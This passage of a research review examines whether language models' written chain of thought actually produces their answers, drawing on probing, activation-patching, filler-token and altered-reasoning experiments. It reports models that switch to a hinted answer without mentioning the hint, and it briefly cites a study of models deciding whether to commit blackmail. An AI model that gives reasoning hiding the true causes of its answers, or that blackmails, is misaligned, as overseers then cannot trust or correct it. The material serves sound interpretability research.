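A number stated in the question was readable immediately. A value that took one calculation was partly readable, and the final answer to a two-step problem was not. Eight other models had similar results on the two-step problem, with at most 26.0% accuracy for the final answer, A, before the writing began. Five of the nine models had exactly 17.8% accuracy, which is probably the score for always guessing the most common digit.

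Kudo and colleagues then tested which activations influenced the answer. They ran Qwen 2.5 7B on one problem, saved its activations and inserted some of them into a run on a different problem, keeping the text of that second run fixed. If the model then gave the first problem's answer, the inserted activations had carried the information that determined it. Replacing activations at the written steps often produced the first problem's answer, while replacing those at the question had little effect. The final answer depended mostly on the most recent steps, such as the one that states the value of B.

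These results are consistent with the model taking its answer from the written text, and Kudo and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is faithful to the final answer in this setting. But they replaced the activations at the written tokens without changing the words. Those activations can also contain silent computation, so the experiment shows where the relevant information was but doesn't prove that it came from the written digits.

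The missing early answer also doesn't show that the models couldn't do these sums silently. The prompts led them to write every step, so they didn't have to calculate ahead. In problems with an irrelevant extra equation, the best probe for that equation's value never exceeded 44% accuracy, even while the models were writing their steps. The models may do a calculation only just before they use the result, which would explain why probes can fail on arithmetic that a model could perhaps do immediately if asked.

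### Questions where reasoning rarely improves accuracy

Written reasoning often does little to improve answers to commonsense questions and similar tasks. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked whether the text has no effect on the answers to such questions or influences them without improving them. They compared the answers that eight models gave before and after reasoning on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Other researchers had found that reasoning helped little on most of these sets.

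Written reasoning changed 25% of the answers of ordinary models and 24% of those of two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B. For three models trained on R1's output, it changed 65% of answers, often from wrong to right. The ordinary models often reached similar final accuracy with far fewer changes. The models trained on R1's output were also less certain before reasoning, so they may be bad at answering without the long reasoning they learned to write.

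One of these three was R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, the model that followed so few errors in Jia and Mu's experiment. The findings are compatible because Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared answers with and without the thinking passage, while Jia and Mu altered only the solution after it. A model's answer can depend heavily on its reasoning as a whole and still not change when one later step contains an error.

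Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer after each step. It usually stayed flat for ordinary models, except on the difficult science questions in GPQA. It rose for the models trained on R1's output, often sharply at the last step. The researchers take this rise to mean that the whole text was necessary. But the last step often contains the answer, so the jump could also come from the model reading what it had just written.

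In a further test, they added a misleading hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain option. Some of the models trained on R1's output switched to that option without mentioning the hint, yet their confidence in it still grew as the reasoning went on. The text seemed to lead them to the answer even though it left out one of the causes. In the reasoning models, confidence in the suggested option was high from the start, even when the text gave the hint as a reason, so written reasoning can include a cause of the answer without having much influence on it.

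### Useful content or extra computation

When written reasoning improves an answer, the improvement may come from the added computation rather than the content of the text. Each additional token involves another round of computation, whatever the token means. Researchers have tried to separate the two effects by scrambling the content of the reasoning and by replacing it with meaningless text.

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, had one model write reasoning for a question, then gave the finished text to a model to answer the question. ("Probe time" means the moment of answering and doesn't refer to probes on activations.) They used eight pairings of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 models, and in some pairings the same model did both jobs. The table shows one pairing's accuracy on MMLU-Pro and on a set of hard mathematics problems.

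| Reasoning supplied | MMLU-Pro | Hard mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| Blocks of three words shuffled | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Intact | 84.2% | 72.3% |

Shuffling the sentences cost almost nothing, and even a random heap of words was much better than no reasoning. To measure how much short phrases contribute, Wang and Wei calculated

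recovery = (accuracy with blocks − accuracy with shuffled words) / (accuracy with shuffled sentences − accuracy with shuffled words).

For three-word blocks on MMLU-Pro, this gives (78.3 − 69.6) / (83.5 − 69.6), or about 63%, so most of the benefit of word order came from adjacent words.

On three multiple-choice sets, Wang and Wei removed every sentence that stated the answer, which took out 3% to 11% of the words. Accuracy barely changed, so the answering model did not need a stated answer. The remaining text still helped about as much after they shuffled its sentences. Accuracy fell gradually as they removed more of the text from the end, so the useful information was not concentrated in the conclusion. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so length and general relevance cannot be the main explanation.

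The shuffled text still contained the facts and intermediate results that the writing model had produced one step at a time. The experiment shows that a model can use these results without following the argument from start to finish, but not that a model could have produced them in any order. In the addition example, 647 is just as easy to find in shuffled text, but the writing model may have needed 604 and 644 to reach it.

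### Filler tokens

Filler tokens are text with no relevant content, such as rows of dots or numbers counting upwards. If they improve an answer, the improvement must come from computation that the text does not describe. Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning with dots in 2023 and saw no gain. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports the same for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on common benchmarks, but warns that larger models might behave differently.

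Some newer models do benefit from filler. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, on 907 fairly easy competition problems and on generated arithmetic. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to solve a chain of equations in which each value depends on an earlier one. Another was to recall a fact, such as the age at which Mozart died, and add a number to it. The models had to answer immediately after the question or after the filler.

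| Model and task | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, competition problems | 45.2% | 51.0% |
| Opus 4.5, arithmetic | 46.8% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek V3, chained equations | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Kimi K2, chained equations | 18.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek V3, fact plus number | 54% | 72% |

Filler does not always improve accuracy. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that filler improved many of 13 models on synthetic reasoning tasks, by up to 13 percentage points, but the gain depended on the model and the type of filler. Greenblatt found no benefit for GPT-4.1, and filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on arithmetic from 53.2% to 31.8%. Repeating the question ten times instead raised it to 68.3%.

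Brauer and colleagues found intermediate results in the activations at the filler tokens. When the model had to add two facts, the first appeared early in the filler, the second later and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, the activations still contained the two facts but not the sum. To test whether the model used these activations, the researchers replaced them with activations from a different problem. On the chained equations, this changed the answer in 34.7% of cases, and in 6.4% the model gave the other problem's answer.

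When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each intermediate value appeared in its activations just before the model wrote it. When it was given filler dots instead, the values appeared in successive layers, in the same order as when it answers immediately. The dots seemed to give the model more room for its usual silent calculation, and there was little sign of a hidden step-by-step derivation.

On the competition problems, the content of the written steps helped Opus 4.5 much more than the extra tokens did. Filler raised its accuracy by about 6 percentage points, while written reasoning raised it by 45, to 90.6%. Counting to 3,000 instead of 300 did not raise accuracy further, so a shortage of filler does not explain the difference. The experiments also show that a model can compute silently while it produces unrelated text, and it might do the same while it writes meaningful steps.

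### What models can solve without writing

The competition problems also measure silent ability. Without reasoning or filler, Claude Haiku 3 solved 9.7% of them, Opus 4 solved 37.0% and Opus 4.5 solved 45.2%. Haiku 3 did worse partly because it is a small model, but Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 are successive versions of Anthropic's large model.

Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025) expresses this ability as a time horizon, which is how long a strong high-school competitor would need for problems that the model has a 50% chance of solving. Without written reasoning, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and the horizon doubled every nine months across models. If that trend continued, the best models would reach roughly nine minutes by December 2026. These figures are rough because they rely on Opus 4.5's estimates of how long each problem would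 take a person.

As silent ability grows, models need their written steps on fewer questions of a given difficulty. Let *t* be the share of problems that a model solves with reasoning and *s* the share that it solves without. If it can also solve nearly all of the latter with reasoning, then

share of its solutions that did not require reasoning ≈ *s* / *t*.

For Opus 4.5 on the competition problems, this share is 45.2 / 90.6, or about 50%. If asked, the model would probably still write full solutions to many of the problems it can solve silently, and these might look no different from solutions it needed to write. A later model that solved more of the problems silently would have a higher share. This could also explain why Lanham and colleagues saw fewer changed answers in larger models and on easier sums.

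The fraction applies to a fixed set of questions, so models won't necessarily need written reasoning less often in practice. People give models harder problems as the models improve, and silent reasoning may still fall far short on problems that take a person hours.

Deleting the written reasoning should do less harm when a model can do more of the work silently. It is less clear that such a model would also be harder to mislead, because on anachronisms, Cox and colleagues' models often abandoned answers they could have given without any written reasoning. How easily a model is misled probably depends on how much weight it gives its own answer compared with what the text says.

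## Can both routes be at work in the same answer?

A model can only compare its own answer with the written one if it has both at the same time. Kang and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-OSS 20B, using three-digit additions such as 204 + 443. When they altered numbers in the written reasoning, the model often still produced the original result, so it must have had another source for it. They also found that an alteration can change which source the model uses, so it is hard to apply their results, or those of similar experiments, to unaltered reasoning.

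### One altered number

GPT-OSS 20B words its reasoning slightly differently each time, so the researchers wrote 256 chains of thought in one fixed format, changing only the numbers. For 111 + 435, the chain of thought gives the partial sums 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546, then repeats the total twice.

Kang and colleagues tested five steps: the three partial sums and the two repetitions of the total. At each step they altered one number and looked at what the model wrote next. For example, if they change 511 + 30 to 611 + 30, a model that relies on the altered number will write 641, and one that gets its result elsewhere will write 541.

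On average, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time, but it did so only 21.1% of the time at the step 511 + 30. When the model first repeats the total, it only has to copy the number it has just read. Even there, it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise wrote the original total. The researchers conclude that in at least half of these cases the model had determined its answer independently of the chain of thought.

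That conclusion is too strong, because changing the total leaves 541 + 5 intact just before it. The model could have recalculated 546 from those numbers, so the answer may still have come from the text. A later analysis in the same paper suggests that this step draws on several sources of the original answer.

### Two copies of 511

The number 511 appears twice in the working, once as the result of the first sum and once at the start of the second. Kang and colleagues altered different combinations of these copies and of the addends 111 and 400, which also appear twice. The table shows how often the next result, 541, changed to match.

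| Altered text | Result changed |
|---|---|
| First 511 | 9.4% |
| Second 511 | 21.1% |
| Both copies of 511 | 100% |
| Both copies of 111 + 400, and the first 511 | 19.5% |
| Second 111 + 400, and the second 511 | 52.7% |
| Both copies of 111 + 400, and the second 511 | 58.8% |

When the two copies of 511 agreed, the model always used them, even if they were wrong. When they disagreed, it usually wrote 541. The researchers argue that in those cases 541 came mostly from the original problem. They add the 19.5% and the 21.1%, which together cover all the altered text, to get 40.6%, and attribute the rest to a silent calculation from 111 and 435. They call this a clear case of justification.

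But these percentages can't be added, because the copies don't act separately. Altering just one copy of 511 changed the result in 9.4% or 21.1% of cases, depending on the copy. Those figures add up to 30.5%, but altering both copies changed the result in every case. Much of the influence that the single changes miss also comes from the text. Altering the second 511 had more than twice the effect when the addends just before it were altered too, so the model had been using those addends to recover the right number. Some of the remaining cases may be due to a silent calculation or to the first copy of 511, which was left intact.

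The final output follows a similar pattern. Altering only the last written total never changed it, while altering the last two totals changed it 99.2% of the time. The correct total, 546, still appeared once in the text, and the model could still have calculated it from the question, but neither prevented the wrong output. Kang and colleagues credit an earlier forum post, *shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, with finding redundancy among the written steps.

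If GPT-OSS 20B does compute the sum silently, it rarely answers with that sum when two written copies agree on a different one. Dalton reports something similar for complete solutions. The final version of a model could solve ten addition problems without any reasoning, but when it was given an earlier version's wrong solutions to them, it repeated the wrong answer on seven and gave the right answer on the other three. The sample is tiny, but the result fits Cox and colleagues' findings with misleading reasoning.

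### Four ways to continue after an error

In the tests so far, the fixed format made the model write a number immediately after the alteration. Kang and colleagues also let the model continue freely after errors at 12 places in each of the 256 texts. Two people labelled 60 of the 3,072 continuations, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all of them.

| Continuation | Human labels | Claude's labels |
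|---|---|---|
| Correction: the model points out the error and fixes it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Recovery: it adds a step that cancels the error | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override: its working leads to a wrong total, but it states the right one | 13.3% | 6.0% |
| Follow-through: the error carries through to the answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |

These shares are approximate. The 60 hand-labelled continuations came from only five addition problems, and the researchers adjusted Claude's instructions until its labels matched the human ones on 57 of the same 60.

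Override is the best evidence of a silent route. In one example, the problem is 148 + 753 and the altered working leads to 601. The model then gives the correct sum, 901, which does not appear earlier in the text. It must have computed 901 without writing the steps, and it used this result instead of the written total.

Kang and colleagues also treat recovery as the model justifying an answer it already had. In their example, the problem is 252 + 175, and the altered working starts with 252 + 500. The model continues with "− 325" and reaches the correct total, 427. But 500 − 325 is 175, so the model may only have been restoring the second addend, which it could do without knowing the total.

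Corrections are the most common case and the hardest to interpret. A model that writes "Wait" and redoes a sum may be checking the arithmetic, or it may have detected a conflict with an answer it already had. A correction also returns the model to its original answer, which under Lanham and colleagues' test would be a sign that the reasoning didn't matter, even if the model had used its text carefully. Kang and colleagues therefore object to judging reasoning only by whether the final answer stays the same after an error. They argue that an alteration can start a new line of reasoning, from which we can learn little about the one it replaced.

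### Forcing the usual pattern of attention

The model may follow an altered number less often because it detects that something is wrong. If so, the step might depend heavily on its text in ordinary runs and lose that dependence only when someone alters it. Kang and colleagues tested this at the step 511 + 30 by controlling how much each token drew on each earlier one through attention. The experiment had three stages:

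1. They ran the model on 20 further addition problems with intact reasoning and recorded its attention patterns.
2. They altered a number in the reasoning for the same 20 problems and recorded the patterns again.
3. They returned to the 256 original problems, altered the number at this step, and made the model use one of the recorded patterns instead of forming its own. They repeated this with every recorded pattern.

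All the texts share a format, so a pattern from one problem fits the tokens of another. The table shows how often the model followed the altered number.

| Attention pattern | Altered number followed |
|---|---|
| Formed freely by the model | 21.1% |
| Recorded from altered reasoning | 14.7% |
| Recorded from intact reasoning | 73.3% |

Forcing any attention pattern on a model could disrupt it enough to change its output. The middle row is a check on this. Patterns from altered reasoning left the rate low, so the jump to 73.3% depends on which pattern the researchers imposed. The model relied heavily on the written 511 with its usual attention, but mostly relied on something else when the number was wrong and it could adjust its attention.

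This looks more like preemption than overdetermination. In an ordinary run, the written 511 would supply most of the result, and another source would take over only when the number looked wrong. The experiment doesn't identify that source, which could also be in the text, since attention may have shifted to the other copy of 511 or to the written addends.

The method also worked less well elsewhere. Patterns from intact reasoning generally raised the rate at other steps, but both kinds of recorded pattern lowered it at the first repetition of the total. At the first partial sum, patterns from altered reasoning made the model output seemingly random numbers close to the expected ones. The researchers suspect that imposing a pattern damages some of the model's mechanisms, and that the model then gives the original answer because more mechanisms support it.

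### Where the model detects the alteration

A second experiment suggests that detection happens early in the network. Kang and colleagues left the text intact and replaced the activations at the number's position, one layer at a time, with activations from a different problem in which the substituted number was correct. Between layers 5 and 19, this usually made the model write the result that the substituted number implied. When they replaced activations in earlier or later layers, the model usually wrote the original result.

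They suggest that the first few layers mark a number that doesn't fit. A replacement before that point gets marked like any altered number. A replacement in the middle layers misses this check but can still affect the result. One in the last layers has little effect, probably because later tokens have already used the original number.

The mark itself is hard to find. Kang and colleagues removed what they call the "doubt" direction, which other work had linked to backtracking. This raised the share of altered numbers that the model followed from 21.1% to 56.6%, while removing random directions had no meaningful effect. But on average, the activations at altered numbers didn't differ from normal ones along the doubt direction. Removing it may just make the model more likely to follow any number, altered or not, and Kang and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

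A model that detects a change in this sense may not be able to report it. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) told four large reasoning models that their reasoning might have been modified and asked whether it had. Half of the texts were unmodified, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The models usually did only slightly better, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. The changes were deletions, paraphrases and irrelevant insertions, which are probably harder to spot than a wrong sum.

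A model's reports also may not match its behaviour. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang and Mahajan (2026) inserted text that conflicted with a model's preferences into its earlier responses. The models often returned to their usual answer without reporting that the text was foreign. Differences in style mainly affected whether they reported the text as foreign, while conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer.

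*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes one way a model could detect inserted text. While Llama 3.1 70B reads a question, it stores information about its intended topic. When asked whether the start of its answer was inserted, it compares the answer with this stored intention. When the researchers replaced the stored activations, the model reported its own untouched answer as inserted. GPT-OSS 20B might similarly compare written numbers with a silently computed sum. But it followed two wrong copies of 511 every time, which suggests that at this step it mainly responds to disagreement within the text.

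### Alterations that change the mechanism

If models disregard altered text, experiments that alter reasoning will understate how much the original text mattered. *Thought Branches* (2025) found this in a very different setting, where models decide whether to commit blackmail or report wrongdoing. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other texts had almost no effect on the decision, and the models often ignored or soon overwrote them. When the model itself generated an alternative sentence at the same point, the effects were much larger, and some kinds of sentence eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing entirely. Sentences about self-preservation, however, had little effect with either method.

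The same problem may affect other experiments. Jia and Mu found that Gemma 2 9B bypassed most altered steps on school word problems. In the original run, the model may have taken its numbers from some of those steps, then ignored them only because the altered version looked wrong. Kang and colleagues think models learn in training to reach the right answer despite mistakes in the text, because human writing contains many small errors and developers reward correct answers.

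Interventions on activations can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a component look important when the model doesn't normally use it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that altered activations often fall outside the range a model produces naturally, and constructs examples in which these activations switch on normally inactive pathways. The output can then match the researchers' hypothesis for the wrong reason. Researchers disagree about how common this is in practice, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports such effects in unmodified language models, mostly through attention, when researchers train an intervention to produce a desired output.

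The 73.3% result comes from combining a wrong number with the attention pattern for a correct one, a state the model would rarely reach by itself. The check with patterns from altered reasoning shows that the type of pattern matters, but it can't guarantee that the model's ordinary mechanism produced the result.

### Two results with probability at once

Counting only the model's top choice for the next token can hide a close runner-up. If the model gave 641 a probability of 70% and 541 a probability of 30% in every run, it would appear to follow the altered number 100% of the time. Kang and colleagues therefore looked at the full probabilities and found that the original and altered results often both had substantial probability. They conclude that a step is "most often both" genuine computation and justification, and that the balance varies from case to case.

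This is their most direct evidence that two processes can operate at once, but it comes from altered text. A simplified model shows why that matters. Let *w* be the support that the written number gives to a result, and *s* the support from all other sources. After the alteration, these favour different results:

P(641) / P(541) = exp(*w* − *s*).

If the two results are equally likely, *w* and *s* must be equal. In the unaltered run, both routes favour 541, so their combined support is *w* + *s*. If *w* is large, the model will write 541 with near certainty, whether *s* is also large or zero. The split in probability therefore reveals *s* only after the alteration, but the attention experiment suggests that the alteration itself lowers *w* and may raise *s*.

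Silent computation is only one of the other sources. If one copy of 511 is wrong and the other is right, the model could split its probability between 641 and 541 while taking both from the text.

The mixture doesn't appear in every test either. Kang and colleagues repeated the first experiment with two other prompts for GPT-OSS 20B, and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The model followed the alteration almost always at some steps and almost never at others, and the Llama model followed it much more often overall. The researchers note that this sharp split may not be typical of ordinary runs. They also found a similar dependence on layers in one of these settings.

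### Parallel pathways in Llama 2

One way around this problem is to trace where an answer comes from without altering the text. *How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) did this for Llama 2 7B, an ordinary model from Meta, on puzzles about invented creatures. A typical puzzle states that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, then asks whether Max is bright. The invented words prevent the model from relying on memorised facts.

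The researchers studied attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer. They converted each head's output into the word it most favoured, to find the heads that contributed the right next word. Several heads, all in the second half of the network, did so at the same time. They then traced the information back through earlier heads to see which part of the text it came from.

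Suppose the model has written that Max is a lempus and that lempuses are tumpuses, and must now complete "Max is a". It can find "tumpus" in the puzzle or in its own restatement of the rule. Dutta and colleagues found attention heads that collected the word from each of these places, and others that collected it from the worked examples in the prompt. The model used its own earlier text when it drew a conclusion from two statements, but mostly used the puzzle when it copied a statement.

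Jia and Mu interpret this result more strongly, as a model solving problems through shortcuts while also following the written procedure. But the pathways Dutta and colleagues traced lead to the next word of a step, which is usually not the final answer. When an attention head copies "tumpus" from the puzzle, it isn't silently computing the answer that Max is bright. Dutta and colleagues also didn't test whether either pathway would have been enough alone.

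To make the tracing manageable, the researchers first disabled between 475 and 663 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, depending on the step, and the model kept about 90% of its accuracy. Networks can compensate for disabled parts, so some of the pathways may have been less important in the full model. Still, the result shows that one model can gather the same word from both the question and its own text in a single run, which overdetermination would require.

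### Shared features with and without written reasoning

If the silent and written routes were entirely separate, we might expect the model's internal state to be quite different when it answers immediately than when it answers after reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared these states in five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They ran each question with and without written reasoning, and kept only those where both runs gave the same answer.

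They analysed the activations at the position of the answer using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Between 33% and 75% of the features active in the direct run were also active after reasoning, depending on the model and the questions. To test whether these shared features mattered, the researchers subtracted them from the activations and measured the fall in the answer's probability:

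Δ*p* = P(answer | original activations) − P(answer | activations without the shared features).

The table shows the average fall for some of the combinations they tested, on the LogiQA logic puzzles and the ARC Easy science questions.

| Model and questions | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ARC Easy | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B, LogiQA | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 2 9B, LogiQA | 0.38 | 0.37 |
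| Llama 3.1 8B, LogiQA | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The shared features were about equally important in both runs. In the direct runs, removing the same number of other active features never lowered the probability by more than 0.20 on average. On multiple-choice questions, the shared features alone restored all of the direct answer's probability, while random sets of the same size restored about 45%.

One explanation is that the model performs the same silent computation in both runs and its written reasoning adds little. Another is that it reaches the answer in two different ways but represents it similarly once it has it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it examines only the position where the model is about to answer. A model that is about to output 647 probably represents that number in much the same way whether it copied it from the text or calculated it silently.

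Wang and colleagues checked whether the shared features merely encode the letter of the chosen option. Removing the features linked to the option letters left the effect almost unchanged. But the shared features could still represent the content of the chosen option, or parts of the question, which appears in both runs. In a published example, the reasoning states the chosen option before the model answers, so the model could have copied it.

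Other evidence suggests that runs with and without written reasoning differ. In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein took a small set of features from runs with reasoning on school word problems and transferred them into runs without it, which made the answer more likely. The reasoning therefore produced something useful that the direct run lacked or had too little of. Jia and Mu cite the study as evidence that reasoning activates different features from direct answering, but Wang and colleagues point out that it used a separate autoencoder for each kind of run, so the two sets of features aren't directly comparable. In Wang and colleagues' own results, the overlap was lowest on school word problems, at 33% to 50%, compared with 48% to 75% on the multiple-choice questions. This fits the idea that the two kinds of run differ more when a model has to work through several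 steps.

The strength of the effect in the two runs was also only moderately correlated, at 0.64 on average. Even a perfect correlation would not settle whether both routes can be at work in the same answer, because the direct answer and the reasoned answer come from separate runs. The direct run shows that the model can reach the answer silently, but the model may not have done so when it wrote out its reasoning.

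## What test could tell redundant reasoning from idle reasoning?

If a model gives the same answer after someone deletes its reasoning, the text may have been either redundant or idle. Redundant reasoning contributes to the answer, though either it or the silent route would have been enough alone. Idle reasoning contributes nothing. Deleting the reasoning doesn't distinguish the two because the silent route produces the answer in both cases. A better experiment would block the silent route and leave the text in place.

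### A test with four conditions

Suppose researchers could switch each route on or off while a model answers four-option questions, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| Routes available | Redundant reasoning | Idle reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Silent route only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Text only | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.90 |

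Removing the text lowers the score by 0.02 in the redundant case and doesn't change it in the idle case. With a few hundred questions, a difference that small could easily be chance. But when only the text is available, the scores in the two cases differ by 0.63.

Since 0.90 + 0.88 − 1 = 0.78, the model must get at least 78% of the questions right in both single-route conditions. This leaves little room for a split that the averages could hide, in which the model needs the text for some questions and the silent route for others. Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses, so researchers would have to ask each question several times.

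Mueller recommends a similar approach for finding redundant causes, which researchers miss when they remove one component at a time. Testing every combination of components would take far too long, so Mueller suggests counting a component as a cause if removing it weakens a behaviour or adding it produces the behaviour. The redundant text in the table passes only the addition test, since adding it when neither route is available raises accuracy from 0.25 to 0.88. With only two routes, though, researchers can test all four combinations.

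### The Shapley value of the text

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, divides a joint result among its contributors. It averages what a contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could join. If *v* is the accuracy with the routes named in brackets, the text's value is

*φ*(text) = ½ [*v*(text) − *v*(neither)] + ½ [*v*(both) − *v*(silent)].

The text's value is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds when the silent route is already there. This is ½ (0.88 − 0.25) + ½ (0.92 − 0.90) = 0.325 in the redundant case and 0 in the idle case. The silent route's value is 0.345 in the redundant case and 0.65 in the idle case. In each case, the text's value and the silent route's value add up to the model's total gain over guessing, which is 0.67 in the redundant case and 0.65 in the idle case.

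The Shapley value shows that the text can contribute, but not that it is redundant. If each route alone gave an accuracy of 0.575 and both together gave 0.90, the text's value would also be 0.325, although neither route would be enough on its own. The four accuracies are therefore more informative than the Shapley value alone.

In *shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, Gao (2023) applied the idea to the numbers within a chain of thought. In a simpler experiment that showed why this might be useful, Gao changed one random number in a model's reasoning on a school word problem by up to 3, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. When the original answer had been right, GPT-4 avoided carrying the error through to its new answer 68% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 33% of the time. On problems that GPT-4 got wrong when it had to answer immediately, it was still right 65%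 of the time after the change. An answer computed from the question alone can't explain those recoveries, so the model probably used the rest of the text or worked out the step again.

Gao then blanked out different combinations of numbers and measured how this affected the probability of each later number. If a model uses the majority value among three copies, removing any one copy changes little, but the Shapley method gives each copy a third of the credit. On one sample text, the credit was spread more widely in more capable models.

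Gao rescaled the credit so that it added up to 1 for each later number, however much influence the text had in total. A redundant chain would therefore get a total of 1, and so would a nearly idle one if its numbers had any measurable positive effect. To compare the text with silent computation, researchers need to include the silent route as a contributor. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with every number in the text. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, proposes a method that takes less, because the number of forward passes grows only in proportion to the number of parts.

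### Unused backups and self-repair

High accuracy with the text alone shows that the text can produce the answer, but not that it did so when both routes were available. A model might use its correct written partial sums only when the silent route is blocked. Its accuracies could then match the redundant column exactly, even though it didn't use the text in the ordinary run. Low accuracy with the text alone is better evidence that the reasoning was idle, provided that the block didn't also stop the model from using the text.

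Networks do reorganise in this way when researchers disable parts of them. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer then often contributed more to the answer, and some late layers that normally lower the leading word's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the answer's lost score.

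McGrath and colleagues illustrate the problem with a formula. Let the output be *y* = *x* + *f*, where *x* is normally *u*. The backup *f* is 0 as long as *x* = *u*, and becomes *u* if anything changes *x*. In an ordinary run, *x* supplies the whole output. If researchers set *x* to 0, *f* becomes *u* and *y* stays the same, so *x* seems to have had no effect. If *x* is the silent route and *f* is the written reasoning, blocking the silent route can make it seem that the text normally produces the answer, when it was only a backup.

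McGrath and colleagues could detect the takeover because they also measured each layer's contribution in the intact network. A test of written reasoning needs the same kind of measurement from an unaltered run. Kang and colleagues came close to this by making GPT-OSS 20B use attention patterns recorded from intact reasoning.

### How to block the silent route

One test is to hide the question and have the model answer from its written reasoning alone. The model may fail because it doesn't know what to answer, even if the reasoning is sound. It may also succeed by reconstructing the question. The partial sums for 204 + 443 contain both numbers in pieces, so a model could recover the numbers and add them silently. If researchers block only the final answer's access to the question, the activations at the reasoning tokens can still contain a silently computed total. Running the model afresh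 on the reasoning text alone avoids that problem.

A more selective method is to disable the attention heads that fetch information from the question. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, studied models counting records scattered through a long passage. When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning, they disabled the heads that attended most to the records. The count changed by an average of 54.5% of the true number, compared with 4.0% when they disabled random heads in the same layers. With reasoning, the model looks up the records one at a time as it writes, so researchers would have to disable such heads only at the final answer to keep the written reasoning intact.

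Another approach is to give the model reasoning from a different question, so that the text supports one answer and the question another. This blocks neither the silent computation nor the use of the text, so even if the model gives the question's answer, the text alone might have been enough to settle the answer. The mismatch can also make the model treat the text differently, as altered numbers did in Kang and colleagues' experiments.

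*The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) describes controls for transplanting reasoning from one run to another in diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The transplanted reasoning comes from a run with the same evidence, opposite evidence or no evidence, or it is scrambled or blank. The same-evidence transplant shows whether moving the text does any damage by itself. The scrambled version shows whether the words have an effect when out of order.

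Transplants work best when they remove only one influence. In *Thought Branches*, a model answered questions that came with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion. The researchers selected written reasoning that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied parts of it into a prompt with the same question but no hint, then sampled 100 continuations. The hint could then affect the answer only through the copied text, although the model could still compute an answer from the question.

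Researchers can also try to erase the answer from the activations, much as Elazar and colleagues erased grammatical information from BERT. Li and colleagues tried this with the direction that corresponds to the answer's token. They subtracted 1, 3, 5 or 10 times the activations' component along that direction, and reported the result for whichever strength changed the answer's probability most. Subtracting more than 1 times the component reverses it. At 10, the edit leaves −9 times the original component, which pushes the model away from the answer, so a large effect at that strength doesn't show that the model needed the original component.

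The timing of the edit also matters. Erasing 647 at the final answer could damage both routes, since they may share a representation there. Erasing it before the reasoning starts lets the model compute it again later. Random edits can again serve as a control, and Wang and colleagues matched some of their random edits to the length of the real edit.

Even a well-placed edit can disturb other layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers tend to cancel part of what the previous layer added. This happens in ordinary runs, and the strength of the correction depends on the previous layer's output. Erasing information at one layer therefore changes what the next layer does, and the next layer might have removed that information anyway.

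### Reasoning that states its own answer

A model could do well in the text-only condition by copying a last line such as "The answer is 647", even if the steps before it were useless. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) describes this ambiguity in experiments that pass one model's reasoning to another. The text may help the second model continue the reasoning, or it may only supply the answer.

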